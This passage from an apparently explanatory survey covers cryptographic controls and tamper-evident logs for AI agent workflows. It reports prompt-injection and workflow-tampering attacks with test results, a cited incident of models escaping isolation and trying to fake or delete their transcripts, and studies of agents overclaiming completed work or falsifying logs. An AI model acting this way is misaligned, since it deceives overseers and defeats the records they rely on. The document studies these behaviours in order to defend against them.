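(Weng and colleagues' own streams begin with an additional block that holds the full text of the task and triggers no action.)

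When the task starts, NCS checks the signature on the head and stores 08fd as the digest the next block must have. It computes the digest of block 1, finds a match, and releases the scan instruction to the model. The model drafts a call. If the tool and arguments fit the instruction, NCS runs the call, and the required digest becomes c3a7.

If an attacker removes the scan and supplies block 2 first, NCS computes c3a7 instead of the expected 08fd and ends the session. If the attacker changes the partner in block 3, the block's digest no longer matches the one in block 2. Updating block 2 to match changes its digest too, so the attacker would also have to alter block 1 and then the head, which requires the staff member's key. The zeros and the block count prevent anyone from adding a fourth instruction at the end.

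NCS has to check every block, not just the signature on the head. Weng and colleagues tampered with a five-step stream in three ways, by swapping two blocks, changing one byte, and adding an unsigned block. A version of NCS that checked only the head accepted all three altered streams, but checking the digests exposed each change.

A log of past steps uses hashes in the opposite direction, with each new entry containing the digest of the previous one. The log can grow as long as the agent works, and any later change to an entry is detectable. But if the agent skips the scan, the log A, L, H, E is still intact, and nothing in it shows that a scan was required. A signed stream fixes what should happen, but it would be just as valid if the agent had never started. NCS therefore also tracks which steps have succeeded and releases later instructions only on that basis. For the export, the retailer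 likewise needs both the signed plan and evidence that the agent followed it.

Signing so far ahead makes the plan rigid. Each block has exactly one successor, so a stream for the full workflow would fix one of the retailer's three valid orders and exclude the other two. The signer also can't include the digest of a file that A hasn't produced yet. For missing values, NCS lets an instruction fix some arguments, such as the partner, and leave slots for others, with limits such as a list of permitted values. But if the slot for the file accepted any file, the agent could again add dates of birth after the approval, so the retailer would have to tie the slot to the digest that the scanner reported. Where the order of items doesn't matter, as in a batch of invoices, NCS can ignore the order but still count duplicates.

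An in-toto owner sets the rules for other people's work, but in NCS the person who wants the task done can write and sign the stream. A salesperson in a hurry could sign a stream with E as its only action, and it would pass every check described above. Weng and colleagues assume that the company has rules about which roles may do what, but they leave linking those rules to the signing keys for future work. Until that link exists, the retailer would need a separate check that every stream containing E has A, P, L and H before it in a permitted order. This check would apply the precedence rule from the previous section to the plan before the run begins.

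### When the agent needs a step nobody foresaw

Suppose the scanner cannot read clean.csv because the anonymising program saved it in an outdated text encoding. A human employee would convert the file and carry on, but under NCS the task stops until someone signs a new stream, because no block contains a conversion. Weng and colleagues accept this limit and exclude open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, from their design. For these agents, they suggest signing each action as it occurs. This would produce a trustworthy history, but nobody would have authorised the sequence in advance.

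in-toto leaves more room. If the agent looks up the encoding in a manual, this has no effect on verification, because no file in the layout changes. The conversion does have an effect, since the scanner's input no longer matches A's output. The owner can prepare for such cases with a sublayout. Here the main layout names a trusted performer for one stage of the work, and that performer signs a smaller layout for the stage once the details are known. The verifier checks the smaller layout by the same procedure. It then treats the whole stage as a single step, with the inputs of the stage's first step and the outputs of its last.

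The retailer could let its data engineers define a stage called "prepare the file" in this way and keep P, L and H in the main layout. The engineers could then add a conversion but could not remove the scan. Their signing key has to stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could write its own rules for the stage. Someone also has to be available to sign, so an unforeseen step that comes up overnight will probably wait until the office opens.

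### How NCS performed in tests

Weng and colleagues ran NCS on AgentDojo tasks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned. The table gives percentages without a guard and then with NCS.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4 / 0 | 83.3 / 75.0 | 55.6 / 69.4 |
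| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 / 8.3 | 50.0 / 44.4 | 41.7 / 33.3 |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0 / 0 | 69.4 / 75.0 | 63.9 / 75.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4 / 0 | 58.3 / 58.3 | 30.6 / 50.0 |

The remaining 8.3% for GPT-4o-mini came from one type of attack, which succeeded if the agent merely mentioned a certain hotel in its answer. NCS controls tool calls, not what the agent writes.

In another test, the attacker changed only the tool's arguments, for example replacing an $85 payment to a utility company with a $500 payment to someone else. Without a guard, the attack succeeded in 100% of 85 such cases against GPT-4o-mini, 51.8% against DeepSeek-Chat and 9.4% against GPT-5 Reasoning. With NCS it never succeeded, as expected when the signer has fixed the payee and the amount. GPT-5 Reasoning's low rate is weak evidence of resistance, because the model produced a valid call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and eight of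 those carried the attacker's values.

The drawbacks of NCS were clearest on 30 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do office work. Without any attack, NCS reduced the overall utility score from 49.0% to 40.5% and the number of fully completed tasks from five to four. With malicious files in the workspace, the unguarded agent followed the instructions in them in six of the 30 tasks, while the agent under NCS did so in none. The cryptography took less than 1.2 milliseconds for a whole stream, but runs under attack took about 18 times as long because the agent had to plan again after each refusal.

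Most of this evidence concerns the benefit of restricting calls in advance, which does not require a hash chain. Progent, which limits tools through written access policies and uses no signed stream, also stopped every attack when Weng and colleagues compared the two systems on a newer model, Kimi 2.6. Only the experiment with the altered streams tested whether the plan itself was protected, and it involved three alterations of one short stream.

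### Workflows learned from past runs

in-toto and NCS both depend on a person who knows the required steps and signs them. Some agents instead take their workflows from a shared repository. Many agents upload records of finished runs, called trajectories, and a server condenses them into general workflows that other agents can follow on similar tasks. No single author can vouch for the result. Li, Chen and Li (2026), in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories*, examine what happens when someone tampers with such a workflow, which they call a workflow invalidation attack.

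In their threat model, the attacker can read, change, add or delete anything in the repository. The attacker also controls a minority of the agents that upload runs, but cannot forge other agents' signatures or interfere with an agent after it has downloaded a workflow. The attacker can alter a workflow in four ways, trying each time to keep it plausible: delete a step, insert a misleading one, change a step's content, or reorder steps that depend on each other. For example, a shared workflow for preparing customer data could lose its scan and still look complete to an agent that had never done the job.

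Li and colleagues measured the damage on mathematics problems, short programming tasks and fact-checking, using three small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the agent solved a task with the original workflow but failed it with the altered one. They report a success rate of up to 90.12% in their abstract, but their results table includes one higher value, 92.44%. In the worst case, reordering the steps reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 83.53% to 10.37%. The agents had no protection, and the models are old and weak by current standards. A stronger model might notice that a workflow makes no sense and ignore it.

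For protection, each agent signs its runs before uploading them. The server filters out runs that look abnormal and builds workflows from the rest. An agent that downloads a workflow also fetches some of the signed runs behind it, checks their signatures, and looks for evidence of each step it is about to take. It fetches only the runs that it needs up to the next branch of the workflow, and then more once it has chosen a branch. For a given step, let α be the fraction of fetched runs that support it:

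α = supporting runs / fetched runs

The agent accepts the step if its order agrees with the runs and α exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, eight supporting runs out of ten would be enough, but six would not. If any step fails, the agent stops.

This method detected an average of 79.97% of the altered workflows across five datasets. On the dataset that mixed all the task types, its F1 score was 85.26%, compared with 58.04% for the best of three simpler methods. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged workflows that someone had really altered, and is high only if both are. Detection improved as the agent fetched more runs, up to about ten, and detecting insertions and reorderings took more runs than detecting the other changes.

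The method missed one altered workflow in five and wrongly flagged about 15% of the sound ones. The F1 score overstates how well it would work in practice, because the figures for the mixed dataset imply that nearly two thirds of its workflows had been altered. If an attacker altered only 100 workflows out of 10,000, the method would, at the same error rates, flag about 81 altered workflows and about 1,440 sound ones, so roughly 95% of the alarms would be false.

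Signatures and digests do not produce errors of this kind, because two digests are either equal or not. But a learned workflow is a summary, and no digest can show that a summary is faithful. One step called "clean the data" may stand for six operations in one run and nine in another, and someone has to judge whether they amount to the same thing. Li and colleagues give this task to a language model, Qwen3-8B. The signatures still prove that the runs are genuine, but the judgment of whether the runs support the step varies with the model used. When two other small models replaced Qwen3-8B, F1 on the mixed dataset fell to 78.74% and 76.18%.

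The judge's instructions also allow minor omissions if the method is otherwise clear. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but the judge could easily treat skipping a scan as minor if the scan doesn't change the file. An attacker can also try several versions until the judge accepts one. If each had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass about two thirds of the time. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt this way and list this as a limitation.

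A signature protects the contents of a run but does not show whether the repository has withheld other runs. Li and colleagues assume that honest agents produced most of the runs behind any workflow. Even if they are right, a compromised repository could send only the few runs that suit the attacker, and α would then measure agreement within a biased sample.

Even a perfect judge with a complete set of runs could establish only what agents usually did. If most of them had skipped the scan, a workflow without P would match the evidence closely. The retailer could still use shared workflows for advice on how to anonymise a file or query the contracts database, but the requirement that P, L and H come before E has to be in a definition signed by a responsible person.

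## Recording each step so that later changes show

A signed workflow definition fixes which records the gate must find before an export. The run must then supply those records. An administrator might later try to change them after a complaint, as in the earlier example, and so might the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts an incident in which OpenAI's models got around their isolation during internal security tests and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of what the agents had done.

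### The fields of a step record

Suppose the agent looks up the contract first, so that the run follows the order L, A, P, H. The scan then produces the third record, which might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the scan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 7731 | Keeps a scan from another run from counting in this one |
| Record | 3 | Gives later records something to refer to |
| Step | Scan | Matches the record to a step in the workflow definition |
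| Performer | Scanning service | Determines whose public key the gate uses |
| Input | Digest of clean.csv | Identifies the file that the service scanned |
| Output | Digest of scan.json | Identifies the report that the officer should have read |
| Result | No personal data found | Distinguishes a clean file from a completed scan |
| Parent | Digest of record 2 | Places the scan after the anonymisation |
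| Time | 14:02:10 UTC | Helps with deadlines and investigations, if the clock is right |
| Signature | The service's signature over everything above | Exposes changes and identifies the key |

Some formats record a step's result only as success or failure. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), for example, requires a true-or-false field called "success". It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, the organisation behind many internet standards. A scan can succeed and still find something, and P counts only if the scan found nothing, so the retailer also needs a field for the finding.

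The hash must cover every field that the gate relies on. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a log in which each row's hash covers the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash, but not the inputs, outputs or error message. An administrator could change an output from "phone number found" to "no personal data found", and the row would still pass verification. The signature wouldn't reveal the change, since it covers only a digest of the row hashes. Stone nevertheless writes that a change to any field is detectable.

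The timing of the record also matters. The software can record the result of a check such as P only after the check finishes. But if it waits until after the export to record it, a crash during the upload may leave no record. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) requires high-risk systems to record the decision before any action that changes external data, and expects them to record the outcome afterwards. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool for recording research experiments that also handles agents. K-Veritas logs each action of a chosen type before the action can take effect.

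### One fixed form before hashing

A hash function works on bytes, and software can write the same record as different bytes. Most of these formats use JSON, a text format for structured data. JSON treats the following two lines as the same object:

`{"step":"scan","findings":0}`

`{"findings": 0, "step": "scan"}`

The two lines have completely different digests. If the scanner signs the first and the gate's database returns the second, the signature check fails even though nobody has changed the content.

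The usual remedy is a canonical form, one agreed way of writing each record. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, leaves lists in their original order, and writes text and numbers by fixed rules, so 4.50 becomes 4.5. Both lines above become `{"findings":0,"step":"scan"}`.

A carelessly designed canonical form can make different records look the same. JCS treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. The contract numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become 9007199254740992, so one signature would be valid for both contracts. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Stone's format has a similar problem because it joins the fields with colons and has no rule for a colon inside a field. An action of type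 "a:b" with tool "c" gives the same string as type "a" with tool "b:c".

Sahu hashes the previous record's bytes exactly as they appear in the file, so checking the links doesn't require a canonical form, although checking the signatures still requires one.

### The forward hash chain

The signature on a record exposes changes to that record. But if someone removes a whole record or changes the order, every remaining signature is still valid. To protect the sequence, the software could hash the entire log after each step, but it would have to reread everything each time. A hash chain achieves the same with less work, because the previous digest stands in for all the records before it. With rⱼ for record j and ℓⱼ for link j:

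ℓ₀ = 0

ℓⱼ = hash(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ rⱼ)

ℓ₃ expands to hash(hash(hash(0 ‖ r₁) ‖ r₂) ‖ r₃). It depends on all three records and their order, but the software had to hash only one new record to compute it.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that a final link fits only one history. Suppose two different logs of equal length end in the same link. If the inputs to the last hash differ, someone has found two inputs with the same digest, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. If the inputs are the same, the last records and the links before them match, and the same argument applies one step back. Since the logs differ somewhere, this must eventually lead to two different inputs with the same digest. If one log is longer, the shorter one may run out first, and the attacker then needs records whose link is all zeros. Kao also counts this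 case as two inputs with the same digest, but it strictly needs a separate assumption, that nobody can find an input with an all-zero digest.

The table shows the links for the retailer's run, where records 1 to 4 are L, A, P and H. The four-character values are again invented.

| Link | Original log | Record 3 altered | Record 3 deleted | Records 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 7b21 | 7b21 | 7b21 | 7b21 |
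| ℓ₂ | 4e90 | 4e90 | 4e90 | a3d6 |
| ℓ₃ | d15c | 61fe | c807 | 1f4b |
| ℓ₄ | 92af | 38b0 | – | e672 |

Altering the scan's result changes ℓ₃, which in turn changes ℓ₄ even though record 4 is unchanged. After the deletion, the approval moves up to third place, so the third link becomes hash(4e90 ‖ r₄) and the log ends there. Swapping the scan and the anonymisation changes every link from ℓ₂ onwards. Anyone who kept the original final link, 92af, will notice a mismatch in all three cases.

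However, computing a hash requires no key, so an administrator who alters record 3 can also recalculate and replace the links. To prevent this, each record should include the previous link before its performer signs it, as in the formats of Sahu and Sharif. The officer's signature on record 4 then also covers the link d15c. If someone deletes record 3, record 4 still contains d15c, but the record now before it produces 4e90. To alter the scan's result, an attacker would need the scanner's key to sign a new record 3 and the officer's key to sign a new record 4 with the changed link.

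Sahu supplies a two-record log for testing software that checks such chains. If someone changes the user's name in the first record from "alice" to "mallory", the software should report a signature error on line 1 and a broken link on line 2.

### Lost endings, forked histories and rewrites

A link protects a record only once another record follows it. Suppose the officer approves the export in record 4 and withdraws the approval in record 5. If an administrator deletes record 5, the other four still form a valid chain, and the gate releases the file. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted records at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 records. The hash chain revealed the change at every position except the last record.

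Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that holds a digest of all the links and, preferably, the number of records. Someone who cuts off the end of the log removes the closing record too, so the remaining log looks like one from a session that crashed. The closing record therefore helps an auditor who treats every unclosed log as suspect, but not the gate, which has to release or block actions while the session is still open.

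A log can also fork into two histories. Suppose the officer refuses the export on Monday and approves it on Tuesday after a call from the sales department. Whoever runs the log could attach each decision directly to record 3, then give the gate the history that ends in approval and an auditor the one that ends in refusal. Both chains are valid, and neither reader has reason to suspect that the other chain exists. Kao calls the property proved above "non-equivocation", a term that usually means nobody can give different readers different histories. The proof doesn't rule out a fork, because the two histories have different final links.

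Finally, someone who holds all the signing keys can rewrite the log from any point onwards, and Sahu states that nothing in the format detects this. If each service signs its own record, an attacker needs the scanner's key and the key for every later record to fake a scan result. If a single gateway signs the whole log, the attacker needs only the gateway's key.

### Keeping part of the evidence elsewhere

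In all three cases, the reader has nothing to compare the log with. The simplest remedy is to save the latest link and the number of records somewhere that the log's administrator cannot change. Sahu suggests a "head assertion", a signed statement that identifies the chain and gives its number of records and the digest of the last one. If the gate had saved such a statement after the officer withdrew the approval, a log with only four records would fail the comparison. A rewritten log would also fail, even if all its signatures were valid, because it would end in a different link. But a saved link protects only the records that existed when it was saved, and only for readers who can access it. The auditor in the example would still need to ask the gate for its copy.

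#### Merkle logs

A hash chain is awkward when a reader wants to check one record out of millions, because the reader needs every record between it and a trusted link. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest remains, called the root. For four records:

h₁₂ = hash(hash(r₁) ‖ hash(r₂))

h₃₄ = hash(hash(r₃) ‖ hash(r₄))

root = hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

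To prove that the scan's record is in the log, the log's operator supplies r₃, the digest of r₄, and h₁₂. The reader computes the digest of r₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares that root with one from a trusted source. The length of this inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a log of a million records requires only about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that the proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB. The partner firm could check the retailer's scan this way without seeing records of exports to anyone else.

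A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with all the records of an older one. If the log grows from four records to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to a digest of the four new records. A reader who kept the old root needs only that digest to confirm that nobody has removed or changed the first four.

Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind, called Certificate Transparency, to check the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* describes consistency proofs as a guarantee that such a log has not forked. The guarantee holds only if readers compare their roots, because each branch of a fork has valid proofs for its own past. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adding a Merkle tree exposed none of the ten forks they tried. It did expose the changes to the last record, because the tree already contained that record's digest.

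#### Outside witnesses

A witness is an independent party that receives each new root or link and signs it. In Keita and Homan's K-Veritas, an outside service signs an opening record and, when the session ends, a seal over the chain. The service receives only digests, so it learns nothing about the data. The agent's operator never holds the signing key and so cannot rewrite a sealed session alone, although someone who stole the service's key could.

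A timestamping service can act as a witness by signing any digest together with the current time, which shows that the record existed by then. It doesn't check the digest against earlier ones, so it would sign both branches of a fork. To prevent forks, the witness has to store the latest root for each log and refuse to sign a root that doesn't extend it, and every reader has to reject roots that lack that witness's signature.

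#### Blockchain anchoring

The retailer and its partner may not agree on a witness, especially once they are already in a dispute. They can instead use a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that no single company can change past entries. In the *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software builds a Merkle tree for every batch of records and publishes a digest of its root joined to the previous published digest:

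Rₜ = hash(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t. Only Rₜ and a reference to the previous value go onto the blockchain. If the operator publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. With this layer, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all ten forks. They ran each case once on artificial data and didn't compare their system with a witness or timestamping service.

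Based on transactions on a test network, for 100,000 records in batches of 100, publishing would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one record per second, up to 100 seconds of records would be unprotected at any time. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

Anchoring fixes a latest possible date for a record, but the order of entries on the blockchain doesn't reliably show the order of the work, because it can depend on fees and network delays, as Brömme points out. The operator also has to keep the records and proofs, since nobody can recover them from a 32-byte digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits. They say a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler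 for two firms with an agreed auditor. The retailer's gate mainly needs its own copy of the latest link, and a blockchain becomes useful only if the partner might later dispute the records.

### Branching work and Execution Context Tokens

A single chain puts every record in one line, but the retailer's contract lookup can run at the same time as the anonymisation and the scan. If two services add a record after the same link, the chain splits, and a strict verifier will treat this as damage. Sahu therefore allows one writer per chain, and Sharif puts parallel work into separate sessions. The *Agent Flight Recorder* passes all records through one writer, which adds an order that the work didn't have, and marks the records of steps that ran at the same time.

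Nennemann (2026), in *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows*, lets a record have any number of parents. The records then form a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows with no way to follow them back to the starting point. Each token is a signed piece of JSON that travels with a request from one service to another. Its fields, called claims, largely match those in the table at the start of this section:

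| Claim | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| jti | Identifier of the record | Yes |
| wid | Identifier of the run | No |
| exec_act | Step | Yes |
| iss | Performer | Yes |
| aud | Services that should check the token | Yes |
| par | Identifiers of the parent records | Yes, but the list may be empty |
| inp_hash, out_hash | Digests of the input and output | No |
| iat, exp | Times of issue and expiry | Yes |
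| ext | Anything else | No |

No claim records the result, so the retailer would have to put "no personal data found" into "ext" and make the gate require it, since software ignores extensions it doesn't recognise. The gate would also have to require the two digests, because without them the token for P would not show which file the service had scanned.

In the export, A and L have no parents. P has A as its parent, H has P and L, and E has H. When the token for H arrives, the receiving software first checks the signature and then the graph:

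1. No other token in the run has the same identifier.
2. The tokens for P and L are already in the store of verified tokens, or arrived with the request and passed their own checks.
3. Neither parent has a time of issue later than H's, apart from a tolerance for inaccurate clocks. Nennemann recommends 30 seconds.
4. Following the parents back never leads to H again.
5. The parents come from the same organisation's identity system, or from one that it has agreed to recognise. This is a recommendation, whereas the other four are requirements.

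The time check alone cannot establish the order. If the officer approves at 14:00:00 and the scanner finishes at 14:00:20, the scan's time of issue is still within the tolerance, so the approval passes even though it came before the scan finished. Without any tolerance, the gate would reject valid approvals whenever the scanner's clock ran a few seconds fast. Nennemann therefore relies mainly on the second check, which prevents the software from accepting H until it has accepted P and L, regardless of their timestamps.

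This establishes the order in which the software accepted the tokens, which may differ from the order of the work. A parent reference is only an identifier, so if the agent can choose the identifier for the scan's token, it can put that identifier into the approval request before the scan starts. The draft lets software hold a token until its parents arrive, so the software could hold H until P arrives, and H could then pass if their times differ by less than 30 seconds. Two tokens could also list each other as parents, which is why the fourth check is necessary. The retailer could prevent such advance references by adding a digest of the parent token in "ext", since nobody can know the digest before the token exists. The digest would also prevent the scanner's operator from later replacing the token with another under the same identifier.

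The graph checks also don't determine whether a token lists the right parents. A token for H with no parents passes all five checks, so the gate still has to compare the graph with the workflow definition. An agent can leave out a parent to hide what influenced its work, and the token's content may be false, as with any record that an agent signs about itself.

Nennemann's draft is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. The IETF lists it as expired since 29 August 2026, with only one version and no replacement. Kuehlewind and Birkholz updated a related draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in September, but it describes a general architecture and doesn't continue the token format. Execution Context Tokens are a useful design, but anyone who builds on them has no maintained standard to follow.

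### Fixed-size records and what to store

The length of a record can reveal something about its contents. A scan record that lists 400 phone numbers is longer than one that lists none, so someone who sees only encrypted records could guess which files had problems. Kao's design, first posted in November 2025, makes every record the same size. Each field is a digest, and a signature covers them all. Kao finds that eight to twelve fields are often enough. With 32-byte digests and a 64-byte signature, each record takes 320 to 448 bytes, regardless of how much data the step processed. In Kao's tests on artificial data, one processor thread produced about 35,000 records per second.

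A gate cannot get a result from a digest alone. It also needs the original event, so that it can hash the event and compare the digests. Hashing doesn't always conceal the content, either. If the result can only be "clean" or "not clean", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. An ordinary computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers within hours and find the one that matches a digest, although Sharif writes that nobody can recover the original data from a digest. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents such guessing, as long as only authorised readers receive that value.

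Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the digests, the links and a few readable details in a fixed-size record, and put the full data in encrypted storage with a different key for each event. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. The retailer could similarly keep the scan's result readable in the record and store clean.csv and scan.json separately. If it stored only digests and later lost its copy of clean.csv, it could not repeat the scan, but it could still ask the partner for the exported file and check whether its digest matched the recorded one.

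Separate storage also makes it easier to delete personal data. European law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but deleting a record breaks the chain. Sharif's draft replaces the record with a "tombstone", which marks it as deleted and keeps its old digest so that verifiers can accept the gap. The original signature doesn't match the tombstone's contents, and the draft doesn't require a new signature. An administrator could therefore remove an embarrassing scan result and call the deletion a privacy request. If the personal data are in separate storage, the retailer can delete them there, or destroy the keys that decrypt them, and leave the signed record unchanged.

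## Choosing who vouches that a step was done

Hashes and signatures preserve a record as its author wrote it, whether or not it is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent that keeps a log of its own runs. They added a hash chain to the log and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

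Signatures have the same limit. Nennemann calls Execution Context Tokens self-asserted and warns that a token does not prove that the task took place as described, that the digests belong to the data the agent processed, or that the agent did the work faithfully. So how far the gate can rely on a record of P depends on who signed it. The retailer has six possible signers.

| Attestor | False or empty record that could still pass | Main cost |
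|---|---|---|
| The agent | "Scan done" when no scan took place | Almost nothing |
| The scanning service | A wrong result from a faulty or dishonest scanner | A service that agrees to sign its results |
| A separate recorder | An exact copy of the scanner's wrong answer | Every call has to pass through it |
| The privacy officer | Approval of a report that the officer never read | Staff time and waiting |
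| Protected hardware | A wrong result from the expected program | A larger machine and slower replies |
| A verifier that reruns the scan | An error that the program makes every time | A second run, and access to the data |

### The agent and its runtime

An agent can easily sign for its own work, but its reports are unreliable even when nobody is attacking it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a code repository before a release. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, and the prompts asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agent missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). It claimed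 a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

False reports are often partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the false claims it examined as overstated success. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a different branch from the one the pull request used, and reported "Done". *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten code fixes that agents in a live system had reported, and four failed. The sample is very small, but the failures are of the same kind.

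The runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, can sign instead of the agent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime signs a receipt for every call with a key the model can't access. The system compares the agent's reply with the receipts. On 1,800 test replies, 1,200 of them with planted errors, it caught 94.2% of references to calls that had never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. It added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. The retailer's gate needs a simpler check, because it can look directly for the scan's receipt and ignore the agent's prose.

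Basu's receipts have two weaknesses for this purpose. First, they use an HMAC, a code that the same secret key both creates and checks, so a partner firm that could check a receipt could also forge one. Second, the published signature formula covers the tool's name, the digests and the time, but not the number of results. Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the signature, but under the published formula it would not. A gate that depends on whether the scan found zero phone numbers or 400 would have to count them from the original output, whose digest the signature does cover.

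### A separate recorder

The runtime's key keeps the model from forging receipts, but the organisation that operates the agent usually controls the runtime too. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the runtime writes the record in all of them. They used a language model to read the source code, and a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts.

Such records can be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research system, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three calls in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 records for one vendor's model lacked calls that the model had made, and nothing in the records showed that calls were missing.

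*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if an agent can leave actions out of its log, even a careful reader cannot use that log alone to confirm that every action was approved. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the log can correctly confirm that every email was approved, and the reader needs a record from someone other than the agent.

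In Dai and colleagues' system, the sandbox (the isolated environment around the runtime) keeps a second log of the traffic between the runtime and the model. Comparing the two logs exposes entries that the runtime omitted or invented. In runs with a new model and rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. On another set of records, a panel of people who saw only the runtime's version flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean originals. For the retailer, a team that doesn't run the agent would need to own the second log; otherwise, one administrator could edit both.

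A recorder can also intercept the agent's tool calls. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes Aegis, a layer between agent and tools that allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The *Auditable Agents* project page lists its overhead as 8.3 milliseconds. Using one component as both recorder and gate is convenient, but anyone who takes control of it can falsify the record and also release the export.

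A recorder can observe only part of what an action does. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe their research assistant of the same name, which records the files each action reads and changes. It labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if it could detect the link directly, "inferred" if a neighbouring action might have caused the change, and "declared" if only the model asserted it. A gate could use these labels by accepting only observed links for P. But the recorder detects a command's effects on files, not what the command did internally, so if a program printed "clean" without reading a row, the record could be accurate even though the scan was worthless.

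Brueckner and colleagues also stress that the agent has no tool that can write to this log. But the log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with all of the researcher's permissions, so an ordinary command could change the log unless the researcher isolates the agent.

### The service, and signatures from both sides

The scanning service has more information about the scan than any recorder, because it ran the scan. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls sign a receipt with its own key. The receipt lists the type of action, the digests of the input and output, and whether the call succeeded. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted receipt, and adds it to a public Merkle log.

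In Figuera's measurements, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, excluding the time to reach a public log. The obstacle is persuading services to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. The retailer can avoid this for P by running its own scanner, but then the partner has to trust the retailer's staff not to sign a false result. Figuera's design doesn't detect a service that colludes with the agent's operator either. It also can't show an auditor any actions the agent took without calling a participating service. That matters less for a gate, which blocks the action if a receipt is missing.

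Caller and service can also both sign. For the scan, this would work as follows:

1. The agent's runtime signs a request that contains the digest of clean.csv and a request number.
2. The scanner checks the signature, computes the file's digest itself and scans the file.
3. The scanner signs a reply that contains the digest of the request, the digest of scan.json and the result.
4. The gate checks both signatures and confirms that the reply belongs to the request.

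The runtime can no longer fake a scan on its own, and the scanner can no longer misstate which file the runtime sent. The scan result still depends on the scanner's signature alone, because the runtime's signature confirms only the request.

The Signet project adds signatures to tool calls. Since version 0.4, the server that offers the tools also signs its responses with its own key. Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving server, which contradicts the same paper's description of Signet. Users of such a system also have to decide which servers' keys to accept, and in Signet they keep that list in a file they edit by hand.

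### What a person's signature covers

For H, the attestor has to be a person, and the first difficulty is ensuring that the record comes from that person. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's policy lets an agent email a document only after someone has approved that recipient and that exact file. For one email, the firm's authorisation server logged an approval with the right recipient and digest four seconds before the mail gateway recorded the delivery. For another, the server has no matching approval, and the only record is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The agent's interface wrote that confirmation, so it shows only that the interface logged a click under the user's account. The second email breaks the policy even though the user may well have meant to send it.

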